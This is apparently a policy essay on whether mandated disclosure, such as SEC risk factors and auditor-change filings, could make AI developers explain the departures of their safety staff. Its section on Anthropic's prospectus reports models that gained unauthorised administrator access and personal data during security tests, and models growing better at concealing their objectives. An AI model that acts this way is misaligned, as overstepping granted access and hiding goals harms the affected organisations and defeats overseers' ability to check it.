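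The evidence for this cause is weaker than the evidence for copying between companies. American police must tell suspects about their rights before questioning them in custody. The courts settled what the warning must convey but not its exact words, and two surveys found 945 different versions in 638 jurisdictions, ranging from 21 to 408 words. *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (Ben-Shahar and Schneider, 2010) uses this as an example of how hard it is to carry out even a simple mandate. The variation also suggests that a rule's words do not produce uniform text on their own. Police forces have less reason than securities lawyers to copy each other, because no central reviewer compares their warnings.

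A rule that leaves the wording open creates a different problem, because filers can choose a flattering account. When American health plans had to reveal how they paid doctors, almost none mentioned that the payments might make doctors behave worse. They more often presented the payments as rewards for better care. Lind's employer, if asked an open question about why she left, could similarly describe its commitment to safety at length.

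### The person leaving may want the bland version too

Lind may be applying to another developer, and its recruiters would find any public statement that she had opposed her chief executive. She may be negotiating severance pay or waiting for shares to vest. Someone dismissed for poor work has even more to gain from a statement that they left for "other opportunities". In each case, the company and the departing employee can agree on a sentence that suits them both but keeps readers from learning the reason for the departure.

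The evidence for this cause comes more from incentives than from measurement. The exit contracts described earlier show that developers valued silence enough to attach money to it, and Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal to sign one shows that some people will give up a great deal to stay free to speak. We do not know how many others would prefer to leave quietly. That number matters for any rule that relies on a corroborating letter, in which the departing person says whether they agree with the company's statement, because most letters would confirm the bland wording if most leavers had helped to choose it.

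### Regulators can see a missing statement more easily than a missing reason

An official can easily see that a company has not filed, but has to know the real reason for a departure to notice that a filing leaves it out. This favours checking whether a statement exists over checking its content.

SEC staff review every public company at least once every three years and can send a comment letter, a written question about a filing. In Cazier and colleagues' data, risk factors attracted such letters in 1,607 of 33,725 cases, just under 5 percent. The researchers read 200 of the letters and found that the most common complaint was a lack of specific detail. Yet risk factors that resembled those of other companies in the industry were slightly less likely to attract a letter, by about 0.5 percent between the 25th and 75th percentiles of similarity. Staff who read many filings from one industry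 may come to treat the usual wording as adequate.

Letters can also move companies away from standard wording. Brown, Tian and Tucker (2018) found that when the SEC questioned one company's risk factors, competitors that had not received a letter added more company-specific information to their own. But a reviewer can work out what is missing from risk factors by consulting accounts, news and competitors' filings, whereas the reason for a resignation may be recorded only in a few internal messages.

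### Why silence is not an admission

If readers treated a bland statement as bad news, companies with nothing to hide would have a strong reason to say more. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of this argument in 1981. They reasoned that if a seller says nothing when buyers know it could prove how good its product is, buyers should assume the worst.

Five hypothetical developers have safety records that score 100, 80, 60, 40 and 20. Each must either publish its true score or stay silent. If all five stay silent, readers assume each has the average score, 60, so the developers with 100 and 80 gain by publishing. Readers now know that the silent developers average 40, so the one with 60 publishes too. The last two average 30, so the developer with 40 publishes, and readers can work out that the remaining one has 20. Economists call this process unravelling.

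Disclosure stops early if publishing has drawbacks, as Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983. Suppose publishing takes 25 points from each developer. The developer with 100 still gains, since 75 is better than the 60 that readers would otherwise assume. The remaining four average 50, so the developer with 80 also publishes and ends up with 55. But the developer with 60 would end up with only 35, which is less than the average of 40 for the last three. It stays silent, and readers cannot distinguish it from the worst. If publishing took 45 points, nobody would do it. The drawbacks of a candid exit filing include legal risk and the exposure of private or commercially sensitive facts.

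Ronald Dye identified another obstacle in 1985, which is that readers may not know whether a company has anything to disclose. This is probably the more serious obstacle for exit filings. Suppose that 100 researchers leave AI developers in a year, ten of them over safety disputes, and that every filing gives the reason as "other opportunities". A reader who took the phrase as an admission would be wrong 90 times out of 100, so the phrase conceals the ten disputes. The developers in the other 90 cases would like to prove that there was no dispute, but it is hard to prove that something did not happen. A signed confirmation from the departing researcher comes closest to proof, provided the company did not pay the researcher to sign it.

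The unravelling argument still fails when the law requires an explanation, because the company chooses how much to reveal in it. The argument also depends on readers noticing what is missing. Many investors do not, judging by how slowly share prices reacted to the wording changes that Cohen and colleagues studied.

### When blandness pays

A simple model shows how these pressures combine. Suppose a frank statement about Lind would do her employer 10 units of harm through legal risk and embarrassment. A bland one would do no harm unless someone caught the omission, and then it would do 50 units through fines and lost trust.

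Expected cost of blandness = chance of being caught × 50

Suppose candour costs a company 10 units and a caught omission costs it 50. Bland wording then has the lower expected cost whenever the chance of being caught is below 20 percent. In general, the break-even chance is the cost of candour divided by the cost of a caught omission.

| Case | Cost of candour | Cost of a caught omission | Blandness pays if the chance of being caught is |
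|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 50 | below 20% |
| Penalty doubles | 10 | 100 | below 10% |
| Cost of candour halves | 5 | 50 | below 10% |
| Cost of candour triples | 30 | 50 | below 60% |
| Candour costs more than the penalty | 60 | 50 | anything, even 100% |

Doubling the penalty has the same effect as doubling the chance of being caught or halving the cost of candour. Which is the best option depends on how far each can realistically change. If the chance of being caught is only 2 percent, the cost of a caught omission has to rise from 50 to more than 500 before candour is the cheaper choice. Laws usually cap fines well below the level this would require. If an exit rule copied SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation, and a frank filing exposed the developer to $2 million in expected legal costs, the fine alone would not make candour worthwhile even if the regulator caught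 every omission.

The chance of being caught usually has the most room to grow because it starts so low. It is the chance that someone discovers the real reason, multiplied by the chance that the regulator then treats the vague wording as a violation. If those chances are 40 percent and 25 percent, the combined chance is 10 percent, and the filer does better with vague wording. A corroborating letter from Lind might raise the chance of discovery to 80 percent, but that would only bring the combined chance to 20 percent, the break-even point. If the regulator also became twice as likely to act on vague wording, the combined chance would reach 40 percent, and the filer would clearly do better to be candid. A rule that collected letters from leavers but accepted "other opportunities" as an answer would lose much of the letters' value.

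How much candour hurts a company also depends on what other companies do. Roughly 6,600 American colleges must publish crime statistics, and Ben-Shahar and Schneider point out that a college which encourages students to report crimes will look more dangerous than one which does not. A developer whose researchers feel free to object could likewise look worse than one whose researchers keep quiet.

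Suppose a frank filing does a developer 10 units of harm when other developers file bland statements but only 4 when most of them are frank, and the risk of being caught gives a bland filing an expected harm of 6. Each developer then does best by matching the others, so the industry could settle into either habit. These numbers are invented, and some executives would be frank even if it hurt their company, but the example shows why the earliest filings under a new rule may matter more than later ones.

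### Whether mandated disclosure can work at all

Ben-Shahar and Schneider, law professors whose attack on mandated disclosure is the best known, doubt that adjustments of this kind would help. They argue that mandated disclosure regularly fails and that the failure is built into the method, because it succeeds only if many unlikely things all happen. Lawmakers must identify the right information and describe it clearly, companies must supply it in a useful form, and readers must find it, understand it and act on it. In *The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure*, an essay for The Regulatory Review, they conclude that mandated disclosure "cannot be fixed".

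Most of the evidence in *More Than You Wanted to Know* (Ben-Shahar 2014) concerns consumers. In one survey, fewer than 1 percent of patients knew the rating of their hospital or surgeon, although the law required its publication. Readers also face what the book calls the accumulation problem, in which each disclosure competes with all the others for attention. It notes that an American taking out a mortgage receives at least 50 forms, so improving one of them achieves little. The book also describes a fictional man called Chris who reads every disclosure he meets, from the warning on his toaster's cord to the terms of his daughter's football league, and who falls asleep over the papers for refinancing his house.

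In *Static Versus Dynamic Disclosures*, Craswell (2013) agrees with "roughly 85%" of this but objects that they never say what would count as success, since every disclosure fails if the standard is high enough. He separates disclosures that help people choose between existing products from those that push sellers to improve the products, such as restaurant hygiene grades and fuel economy ratings. An exit filing could have the second effect. If Paul Reyes knew that he would have to report Lind's objection if she resigned over it, he might wait for the remaining tests, even if few people would read the filing. He would have little reason to wait if he expected a bland filing to be accepted.

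Other critics accept much of the evidence but dispute the conclusion. A contributor to The Regulatory Review's series on the book complains that the book leaves out successes such as the Energy Star label for efficient appliances, and confuses disclosures required by government with terms that companies write to protect themselves. Bubb, in the review *TMI?*, wants researchers to test each disclosure separately instead of starting with a presumption against all of them.

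A later essay in The Regulatory Review's series agrees that disclosure fails consumers, but calls it "a fig leaf for not regulating" and blames the laws that let companies impose unfair terms as long as they disclose them. An exit rule carries a similar risk, because a legislature could require developers to explain why safety staff left and then feel less need to regulate the testing that the staff had argued about.

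The original attack probably applies less to exit filings, whose likely readers are regulators, investors, journalists and researchers. These readers have chosen the subject and can compare hundreds of filings, so poor literacy, weak arithmetic and a dislike of complicated decisions matter far less for them than for a mortgage borrower. *Disclosure as Distribution*, a reply from the same 2013 symposium as Craswell's, says Ben-Shahar and Schneider concede that disclosure can help where some readers are sophisticated, as in securities markets. They also say that expert intermediaries can obtain information without a mandate. The leak about Chloé Bakalar's post showed that this is sometimes true, but a regulator cannot count on a leak every time someone leaves.

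However, experts may not read filings closely either. Accumulation could become a problem for them too, since lawmakers tend to add disclosure duties after each scandal and seldom remove any. The professors' account of how companies respond to a mandate also applies regardless of who reads the disclosure. A developer's lawyers can obey the letter of an exit rule and still defeat its purpose, even when the official who receives the filing is an expert.

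## Risk factors: two decades of a required narrative

Thousands of American companies have had to describe their main risks in every annual report since 2005. Few required explanations have given researchers so much text to study. The readers include professional investors, who are better able than most people to notice empty wording. If such readers were enough to keep a required explanation informative, risk factors should have stayed short and specific.

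### What the SEC expected and what companies wrote

According to Corporate Compliance Insights, the SEC first issued guidance asking companies selling shares to summarise the main things that made the offering speculative, then made this a formal rule for all offerings in 1982. In 2005 it extended the rule to annual and quarterly reports, though the smallest companies are exempt. Paul Atkins, who now chairs the SEC, was a commissioner at the time. In a February 2026 speech, he recalled that regulators expected "two or three pages" on the most pressing risks, according to *SEC Chair Paul Atkins Pushes Risk Factor Reform* by the law firm Foley & Lardner.

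The rule, now Item 105 of Regulation S-K, calls for a plain-English discussion of the material factors that make a company's shares a risky investment. Information is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important. The rule discourages companies from listing risks that could apply to any business. But unlike most of Regulation S-K, it leaves the type, number and content of the risks to each company, as the Committee on Capital Markets Regulation's *Optimizing the U.S. Public Company Disclosure Framework* (2026) points out. An AI developer would have similar freedom in answering a question as open as "Why did this person leave?"

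Companies used that freedom to write at length. The average S&P 500 company devoted just over 12 pages to risk factors in 2020 and nearly 14 in 2024, according to figures from Deloitte and the University of Southern California in Bloomberg Government's *SEC Move to Trim Corporate Risks Galvanizes Safe Harbor Debate* (2026). By 2023 the average company listed nearly 32 risks. Dyer and colleagues found that the median annual report grew from about 23,000 words in 1996 to nearly 50,000 in 2013. They traced almost all of the growth to three subjects: risk factors, internal controls and the valuation of assets at market prices.

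### How a warning protects a forecast

Much of this text exists because of a law on forecasts, the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995. Suppose a fictional chip maker, Halden, predicts revenue of $500 million for next year. Its largest customer then cancels an order, revenue is only $400 million, and the share price falls. Shareholders sue, arguing that the forecast misled them.

The act gives Halden a safe harbour, which protects a company from liability if it meets certain conditions. Halden must have identified the prediction as a forecast and accompanied it with "meaningful cautionary statements" about important factors that could make the result differ. If its report warned that it depended on a few large customers, a judge can dismiss the claim before the shareholders' lawyers see Halden's internal documents. Without an adequate warning, Halden can still win if the shareholders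 can't prove that whoever made the forecast knew it was false, but having the warning is safer.

Courts had already developed a similar principle, the "bespeaks caution" doctrine, under which a clear warning can stop an optimistic statement from being misleading. Companies have to rely on this doctrine for forecasts made in an initial public offering, because the 1995 act excludes those forecasts.

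The law calls for meaningful warnings, but a company can't know in advance which risk will bring down its share price, so it is safest to list as many as possible. Eric Juergens, a partner at the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton, told Bloomberg Government that risk factors were like "a free insurance policy."

A hypothetical example shows why the list grows. Suppose a warning about volcanic ash costs $3,000 in legal time to write, and each year there is a 1 in 2,000 chance that an eruption leads to a lawsuit in which the warning saves the company $10 million. The expected saving is $5,000 a year, so the warning is worth including. The same is true of 30 such warnings about unrelated events, even though in about 98.5 percent of years none of the events leads to a lawsuit. Deleting a warning later saves almost nothing and gives up its protection. Many companies even repeat unchanged risk factors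 in their quarterly reports, though the rule does not require it. The Committee on Capital Markets Regulation attributes this to fear of litigation.

The protection may not cover a company that warns something might happen when it already has. Facebook told investors that its business could suffer if outsiders misused its users' data. Shareholders alleged that the company already knew the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had done so. A federal appeals court allowed their claim to proceed in 2023, and the Supreme Court agreed to review that decision but dismissed the appeal in 2024 without ruling on the question. The same reasoning could apply to a company that warned it "may" lose safety researchers after several had resigned.

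### Evidence that the text still carries information

Risk factors can be useful to investors even if lawyers write them to defend against lawsuits. Campbell, Chen and colleagues (2014), in *The Information Content of Mandatory Risk Factor Disclosures in Corporate Filings*, studied the first years after the 2005 rule. They sorted the words in each section by type of risk, such as financial, legal and tax, and compared them with measures of the risks each company faced. Riskier companies wrote more, and companies gave more space to the risks that affected them most. Share values and later volatility also reflected what the sections contained. The researchers concluded that the SEC had been right to require these sections.

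In *Textual Risk Disclosures and Investors' Risk Perceptions*, Kravet and Muslu (2013) looked instead at changes in the number of sentences about risk, using more than 28,000 annual reports from 1994 to 2007. When a company added such sentences, its shares became more volatile, investors traded them more, and analysts' revised forecasts spread further apart. The pattern was weaker when a company's text departed from that of its industry, which they took as support for the complaint that companies' individual warnings are often boilerplate. Most of the reports predate the 2005 rule, and the count included sentences outside the risk factors section too, so the results are only indirect evidence of what the rule achieved.

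Hope and colleagues found that share prices moved more around the filing of an annual report when its risk factors contained a higher proportion of names, figures and dates. Analysts were also better able to assess the underlying risk of companies that wrote more specifically. These companies may differ from vaguer ones in other ways, so the finding does not prove that making a vague company add names would help its investors. It is still the most useful of these findings for a drafter, because a rule can require specific wording.

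New warnings seem to be more informative than old ones. In *The Information Content of Risk Factor Disclosures in Quarterly Reports*, Filzen (2015) found that companies that updated their risk factors during the year had lower share returns around the filing than companies that reported no change. Cohen and colleagues' strongest trading result, described earlier, also came from changes to the risk factor section. An investor who reads only the new warnings would get much of the benefit of reading them all, with much less effort.

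### Evidence that the duty diluted it

Some companies included risk factors in their annual reports before the 2005 rule required them, to qualify for the 1995 safe harbour. *Carrot or Stick?* (Nelson and Pritchard, 2016) compares these voluntary warnings with the mandatory ones that followed. Before the rule, companies at greater risk of being sued disclosed more factors, revised them more from year to year and wrote more readably than companies at lower risk. After the rule, the lower-risk companies improved and the gap narrowed.

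The rule therefore raised the standard of the weakest disclosures. But warnings from companies at high risk of litigation were significantly informative about how risky their shares were only while disclosure was voluntary. One plausible reason is that choosing to publish a long warning had itself been a signal. If 40 percent of troubled companies and 10 percent of others publish a warning voluntarily, its likelihood ratio is 4. If the law requires all of them to publish one, the ratio falls to 1 unless the content differs.

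Risk factor disclosures may also have become less informative over time. In *Are Risk Factor Disclosures Still Relevant?*, Beatty, Cheng and Zhang (2019) examined whether markets responded to risk factors that investors would not have predicted. They found a reaction before the 2008 financial crisis but a much weaker one afterwards. Campbell and colleagues' favourable results came from the early years, so a regulator who evaluated the rule only once, after three or four years, would have been too optimistic about it.

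People who read the sections tend to be less impressed than researchers who count words. In 2016 the accounting firm EY examined the risk factors of 50 large companies for the IRRC Institute, which funded research for investors. It found the text vague, repetitive and of little help in judging which risks mattered most to each company.

These findings are compatible. Two software companies might each list 32 risks, 29 of which are the same. A statistical study of thousands of companies can detect the effect of the three that differ on each list. A person has to read 64 warnings to find the six, and may reasonably conclude that the documents are boilerplate. There would be too few exit filings for a regulator to rely on statistics to find information that individual readers miss.

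### Why the 2020 amendments did not shorten filings

In 2020, the SEC tried to reduce the length and boilerplate of risk factor sections. It required companies to discuss "material" risks instead of the "most significant" ones. Any company with more than 15 pages of risk factors had to provide a summary of no more than two pages near the front of the report. Companies had to group their risks under headings and put any that could apply to every business at the end, under "General Risk Factors".

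The sections kept growing, which is unsurprising given the design of the changes. Large companies' sections averaged 12 to 14 pages, so many were under the limit and could ignore it. A company with 20 pages could either cut five, losing the legal protection they provided, or add a two-page summary and end up with 22. The summary is also capped at two pages whether the section runs to 16 pages or 90, so it becomes less adequate as the section gets longer.

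The heading for general risks imposed no real penalty either, since a company could move its generic warnings to the end without deleting any. It could also keep a warning out of that section by adding a detail. Changing "An earthquake could disrupt our operations" to "An earthquake could disrupt our Oakland warehouse" makes the warning specific without indicating how likely or costly the disruption would be. The change from "most significant" to "material" risks also restricted little, since a company can have dozens of material risks but only a few that are the most significant.

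Most importantly, the amendments did not change the litigation rules, so courts continued to reward companies for writing more even as the SEC asked them to write less. Jasmine Wang, who teaches commerce at the University of Virginia, told Bloomberg Government that this is why changes to disclosure and to litigation have to go together.

Some of the growth may have been justified. Companies faced a pandemic, a war in Europe and new AI systems in these years, and the US Impact Investing Alliance argued to the SEC that material risks had multiplied. The amendments applied to all reporting companies at once, so no comparison group shows how long the sections would have become without them. But the page counts don't suggest that the amendments made the sections shorter.

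### A shared list of risks and a new safe harbour

In his February 2026 speech, Atkins called risk factors "disclosure written by lawyers for lawyers" and suggested two remedies, depending on what the section is for. If it is for communicating with investors, companies or the SEC could maintain a shared list of general risks, such as wars and natural disasters, which companies could refer to in their annual reports instead of repeating. If it is for defending against lawsuits, the SEC could create a new safe harbour protecting companies from liability for failing to warn about widely publicised events that were reasonably likely to affect most companies.

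In the volcanic ash example, the safe harbour would remove the $5,000 expected saving from the warning, so the company would no longer have a reason to spend $3,000 writing it. A shared list would remove that reason only if courts accepted a reference to the list as an adequate warning. Otherwise a cautious lawyer would cite the list and keep the paragraph.

Companies generally liked the safe harbour. In comments to the SEC that Bloomberg Government collected in April, the US Chamber of Commerce asked for protection covering events that affect most companies. Nasdaq wanted the rule to specify that risk factors look only to the future, which would help companies in cases like Facebook's. The law firm Jones Day suggested treating risk factors as management's opinion. Investors would then have to prove that managers didn't believe what they wrote or had left out facts. Other commenters on the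 company side proposed a page limit, which would force companies to rank their risks but also to give up protection they now have.

Norges Bank Investment Management, which runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund, objected that a war or a natural disaster affects companies differently, so investors most need to know how a particular company would be affected and what it plans to do. A shared list would not give them that information. CalPERS, a California public pension fund, agreed with companies that boilerplate written out of fear of lawsuits is useless, but opposed replacing company-specific text with a list. The New York City Comptroller's Office defended the lawsuits, telling the SEC that "liability drives reliability".

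The safe harbour would also be hard to define. Foley & Lardner notes that courts might disagree about which events are reasonably likely to affect most companies. A regional bank and an airline, for example, would assess a rise in the price of oil differently.

The companies have a strong case on remote, universal hazards, where a warning tells readers almost nothing. But when a general event has particular consequences for a company, the investors' case is strong, and a safe harbour for omitting those consequences could remove useful text along with the padding. Such a safe harbour would suit exit filings poorly. A developer would mostly fear the consequences of what it included, so protection for omissions would make its statement even emptier.

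Neither the shared list nor the safe harbour for general risks had become a formal proposal when Foley & Lardner described them. The published text of Atkins's speech, *SEC Chair Atkins Discusses the Rise of Texas as a Delaware Rival and Disclosure*, carries his usual disclaimer that the views were his own. The SEC was then taking comments on the whole of Regulation S-K until 13 April, according to JD Supra's *SEC Proposes Comprehensive Reform Of Regulation S-K*. By early December it had apparently still proposed neither idea.

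The SEC has proposed changes to other parts of the disclosure system. In May it proposed extending the lighter disclosure rules for smaller companies to most public companies (Baker McKenzie, 2026), and the comment period has closed, according to GableGotwals' *A Summary of the SEC’s Avalanche of Regulatory Proposals*. Smaller companies are already allowed to leave risk factors out of their annual reports. If the SEC extended that exemption too, many companies could drop the section, and how to improve it would matter less. In November the SEC proposed an overhaul of its executive pay disclosure rules, which WilmerHale's *SEC Proposes Sweeping Overhaul of Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Requirements* (2026) describes as the most sweeping since 2006.

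### Anthropic's 69,800 words

Anthropic's prospectus, published on 26 October 2026, is the best current example of how an AI developer writes about danger when securities law requires it to. The risk factors run to 69,800 words, compared with 50,400 for the quantum computing company Quantinuum and 15,600 for Meta when it went public, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026). They fill more than 90 pages, about a third of the document, and would take more than four and a half hours to read at 250 words a minute.

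Some of Anthropic's disclosures are far from standard. The company warns that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", which Mills describes as a first in modern history for a company going public. It also discloses that four of its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. In one case, a model used a password it had found to become an administrator, collected more credentials, changed settings and reached an individual's personal information. Few other companies could copy that passage, because it reports specific, actual events.

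The company is also specific about how it might lose track of its own systems. According to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026), Anthropic says in the prospectus that its models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly carry out its research, including safety research. Misaligned behaviour by those models could undermine that work or affect the training of later ones. Anthropic adds that it may become less able to measure how well its models are aligned because they have become better at concealing their objectives.

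Readers disagreed about how frank this was. Mills called the document unusually candid. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought it played down the danger a good deal, mentioned existential risk only briefly and treated alignment mostly as an ordinary engineering problem. He also considered such prospectuses mostly repetitive boilerplate, with a few parts that matter. The two judgements of the document's frankness rest on different comparisons. A warning about human extinction is remarkable for a prospectus, but restrained compared with what Anthropic's own researchers have written in public.

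The treatment of staff concern shows the difference. In September, Evan Hubinger publicly backed Jacob Coxon's warning and gave a numerical estimate of the risk. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* had already linked the dispute to the coming share sale. Nolan reports that in the prospectus, which appeared almost seven weeks after Coxon's announcement, Anthropic acknowledges concern about existential risk even "within our organization".

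That phrase is informative in one respect, because most companies would not admit that their own employees worry about such a thing. But it does poorly on the tests used for Mara Lind's statement. It contains no name, number or date, and Anthropic could have used the same words if Coxon had stayed. An investor could not tell from the phrase whether five employees or 500 were concerned, whether they included the leaders of safety teams, which decisions they objected to, or whether anyone had left.

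A conventional warning about keeping skilled staff would not supply the missing information. Companies that depend on specialists routinely warn investors that they may fail to recruit or retain them, and they do so whether nobody has left or half a department has, so the warning's likelihood ratio is close to 1. A useful version would give the size of the safety teams at the start and end of the year, the number of people who left, and the number who had objected in writing to a decision about a model. An investor could compare those figures with the next year's.

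A prospectus is also a poor place to look for this information because the rule concerns risks to people who buy the shares, so harm to anyone else belongs in the section only if it would also hurt the company. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complained that the filing has little about the risks to the rest of the public and called for a second prospectus to cover them. Anthropic presents its concern for safety as a business risk, warning that its positions could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action", according to Stanciuc (2026), *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*. If lawmakers put an exit duty inside securities law, a developer could likewise describe how a researcher's resignation affects recruitment costs and reputation, and omit the test results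 that worried the researcher.

Anthropic's first annual report, due in early 2027, will be a better test of its candour than the prospectus was. Readers can compare the two to see whether the account of the four break-ins has gained detail or shrunk to a general warning about security, and whether the phrase "within our organization" is still there.

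## Auditor changes: a required statement that stopped forecasting trouble

Risk factors mostly describe things that may never happen, whereas an exit filing would explain something that already has. A closer comparison is the report that American public companies must file when they change auditor. An auditor is an outside accounting firm that examines a company's financial statements and gives an opinion on whether they follow accounting standards. Like a safety researcher, the auditor is paid by the organisation it checks. It may leave for an ordinary reason, such as its fee, or because it found something the company wanted to hide.

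### What a company must file

Suppose Halden, the fictional chip maker, parts with its auditor, the fictional firm Pryce Doyle. Halden must report the change within four business days under Item 4.01 of Form 8-K, rather than wait for its next annual report, as Debevoise's *Governance Considerations for Replacing External Auditors* (2026) explains. Item 304 of Regulation S-K requires Halden to state whether it dismissed Pryce Doyle or the firm resigned or declined to stand for re-election. Halden must also state whether the board's audit committee approved the change, and whether Pryce Doyle gave anything other than a clean opinion in the past two years.

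Halden must then describe any disagreements with Pryce Doyle from its two most recent financial years and the months since. Item 304 defines a disagreement as a difference of opinion between decision-makers at the company and the auditor about accounting, disclosure or the scope of the audit. It must be serious enough that the auditor would have mentioned it in its report if it had not been resolved to the auditor's satisfaction. If Halden's finance chief wanted to count a $40 million order as this year's revenue and Pryce Doyle's lead partner refused, Halden must report the dispute even if it accepted the partner's decision. Halden does not have to report an early query that Pryce Doyle dropped after seeing the full contract.

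Even if there was no disagreement, Halden must disclose any of four "reportable events":

- Pryce Doyle told Halden that it lacked the internal controls needed for reliable accounts.
- Pryce Doyle was no longer willing to rely on what Halden's managers told it, or to be associated with the accounts.
- Pryce Doyle said that it needed to widen the audit significantly, or that new information might undermine an earlier report, and left before settling the matter.
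- Pryce Doyle said that newly discovered information would have materially affected its earlier reports.

Finally, Halden must show Pryce Doyle the disclosure, ask for a letter saying whether the auditor agrees with it, and file the letter. If the auditor won't write one, the company should disclose that too, according to *Auditor Changes and Disagreements Disclosure*, a checklist from the law firm Cooley.

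### Whether companies have to give a reason

This list doesn't require Halden to explain why it changed auditor. Halden could describe a disagreement in full without saying whether it led to the dismissal. Leaving out the reason also weakens the letter, because Pryce Doyle can only agree or disagree with what Halden wrote, and would have no stated reason to contradict.

Most companies have used this freedom to give no explanation. More than 1,400 public companies changed auditors in 2005, and they gave no reason for nearly three-quarters of the changes, according to an investment research firm's figures reported in Accounting Today's *Glass Lewis Makes Case for Upping Auditor-Swap Disclosures*. The most common explanation, a change of management, accounted for 6.3 percent.

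In *Voluntary disclosure of reasons for auditor changes and the capital market reaction*, Hossain, Mitra and Rezaee (2014) found that managers were more likely to explain an auditor change when the reason was benign and less likely when warning signs preceded it. Investors reacted badly to changes that followed such signs, which suggests that they would have valued the missing explanations.

The SEC may already have tried requiring companies to give a reason for changing auditors. According to Rietberg (1988), in *Auditor Changes and Opinion Shopping*, Form 8-K required companies to identify their reasons until the rules changed in 1988. Fusco's *Is it time to revise 8-K rules on auditor changes?* gives a different history, in which companies before 1988 had to file only if there had been a disagreement. Rietberg's account is probably more reliable because it follows the SEC's releases one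 by one.

Testimony to Congress, which Rietberg cites, suggests that companies were not always candid about their reasons. Of the companies that changed auditors between 1981 and 1984, 19 percent had recently received a qualified opinion, in which the auditor expresses reservations about the accounts. None gave this as its reason for changing. The witness relied at least partly on interviews, so the testimony is not a direct test of the form, but it shows how companies answered an open question about their motives.

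Fusco argues that requiring companies to say why they changed auditors would help honest ones. Because the current rule requires companies to disclose only bad news, every change looks suspicious, including a move to a firm that charges less or knows the industry better. When reformers proposed this requirement in 2008, the accounting firm Ernst & Young predicted that companies would respond with boilerplate. Another firm, BDO Seidman, objected that auditors could not vouch for a company's private motives for dismissing them. Similarly, a dismissed safety researcher writing a corroborating letter could confirm that she had objected to a model's release, but she might have no way of knowing whether her employer dismissed her for it.

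### What the amendments tried to fix

Before 1974, a company had to file only when it hired a new auditor, so it could delay the news of a dispute by leaving the post empty. The SEC then required companies to file when an auditor left and to describe every disagreement, including those they had settled. In 1976 it stopped requiring companies to repeat a disagreement they had already reported, unless the new auditor accepted an approach that the old one had rejected.

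By 1978 the SEC was complaining that the quality of the filings had seriously deteriorated. Some companies reported no disagreements while their former auditors described reportable ones in the accompanying letters. Without those letters, the SEC would have had no easy way to spot the false denials.

A narrower evasion lasted longer. Rietberg writes that many companies and accounting firms would not accept that a difference of opinion could count as a "disagreement". Auditors had their own reasons to go along, since a firm that has lost a client may prefer blaming the fee to starting a public quarrel.

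The SEC also worried about opinion shopping, in which a company looks for an auditor who will approve the accounting treatment it wants. In 1985 it brought a case against Broadview Financial Corporation, alleging that the company had overstated its income by about $4 million. Broadview had approached four of the eight largest accounting firms, besides its own auditor, before finding one that agreed with its treatment. That July the SEC asked for comments on three possible rules. The broadest would have required disclosure whenever a company asked another accountant for an opinion on an accounting issue, even if it kept its auditor. Respondents were overwhelmingly negative and liked that version least.

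The SEC dealt with the argument over the word "disagreement" in rules that took effect in May 1988. The rules broadened the definition and added the four reportable events, which a company must disclose even if nobody disagreed about them. It is harder for a company to dispute that its auditor said it no longer trusted management than to dispute that a conversation amounted to a disagreement.

The 1988 rules also require a company to disclose certain consultations it had with its new auditor before hiring it. The SEC had proposed to cover consultations with other accountants whose views differed from the new auditor's, but dropped this from the final rules. A company that behaved as Broadview did would have to report its talks with the firm that said yes, but not with the four that didn't. Rietberg thought the new rules offered more of the same remedy that had already failed.

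Officials also had trouble finding out when a company had not filed at all. In March 1988 the SEC's chief accountant asked the accountants' professional institute to consider requiring departing auditors to alert his staff if the company's report or the auditor's letter was late (Coulson 1988, *Direct filing by accountants when there is a change of accountants*). The institute replied that it had asked a committee to consider a rule under which every auditor would write to the SEC directly (Chenok 1988). A regulator of AI developers would have the same problem, because it would not know a filing was missing unless someone told it about the departure.

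### The standard sentence

A company with nothing to report still has to say that there were no disagreements. The easiest way is to copy the text of Item 304, insert "no" and add the auditor's name. The table compares parts of the rule, as the SEC adopted it in 1988, with the sentence Halden's lawyers would probably write.

| Item 304 | Halden's filing |
|---|---|
| "two most recent fiscal years and any subsequent interim period" | "two most recent fiscal years and the subsequent interim period" |
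| "any disagreements with the former accountant" | "no disagreements with Pryce Doyle" |
| "on any matter of accounting principles or practices" | "on any matter of accounting principles or practices" |

Real filings follow the rule just as closely. PLI, which trains lawyers, reproduces one from September 2008 announcing that a company had hired PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC). The company wrote that during its last two fiscal years and "the subsequent interim periods" it "did not consult with PwC regarding any of the matters or events" in Item 304(a)(2). A reader has to look up the rule to learn what the company was denying. The company then repeated the disclosure in its annual report, where PLI says it did not belong.

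Cooley advises companies to use the rule's own words for how the relationship with the auditor ended and to avoid looser phrases such as "parted ways". It also says companies commonly reuse the text in the following year's shareholder documents.

Companies do no harm by using the rule's wording to describe a routine change, but companies with something to report use it too. *Is There Transparency In Auditor Change Disclosures?*, by Calderon, Ofobike and Cheh, found boilerplate and a box-ticking approach to Item 304 in a small sample of filings. Several changes followed serious problems, such as weak internal controls or doubts about whether the company would survive, yet many companies were less than forthright about them.

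Companies rarely say they changed auditors because of a disagreement. Of the more than 1,600 that changed auditors in 2004, only 19, or a little over 1 percent, did so because of a disagreement, according to Glass Lewis figures in the trade magazine CFO. Rietberg cites an older study in which 14 percent of changes followed a disagreement. The figures measure different things, because a company can report a disagreement and still deny that it caused the change.

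### The date predicted more than the text

Burks and Stevens (2021) tested whether these disclosures help readers predict accounting trouble. For about 1,400 auditor dismissals, they checked whether the company later restated its accounts (corrected figures it had already published), had material weaknesses (serious gaps in its financial controls), or was removed from its stock exchange.

Roddel (2021) reports in *Disclosures on auditor firings are useless in forecasting restatement trouble, study shows* that disclosed disagreements and other auditor concerns did not systematically predict restatements. In the terms used earlier, their likelihood ratio was close to 1.

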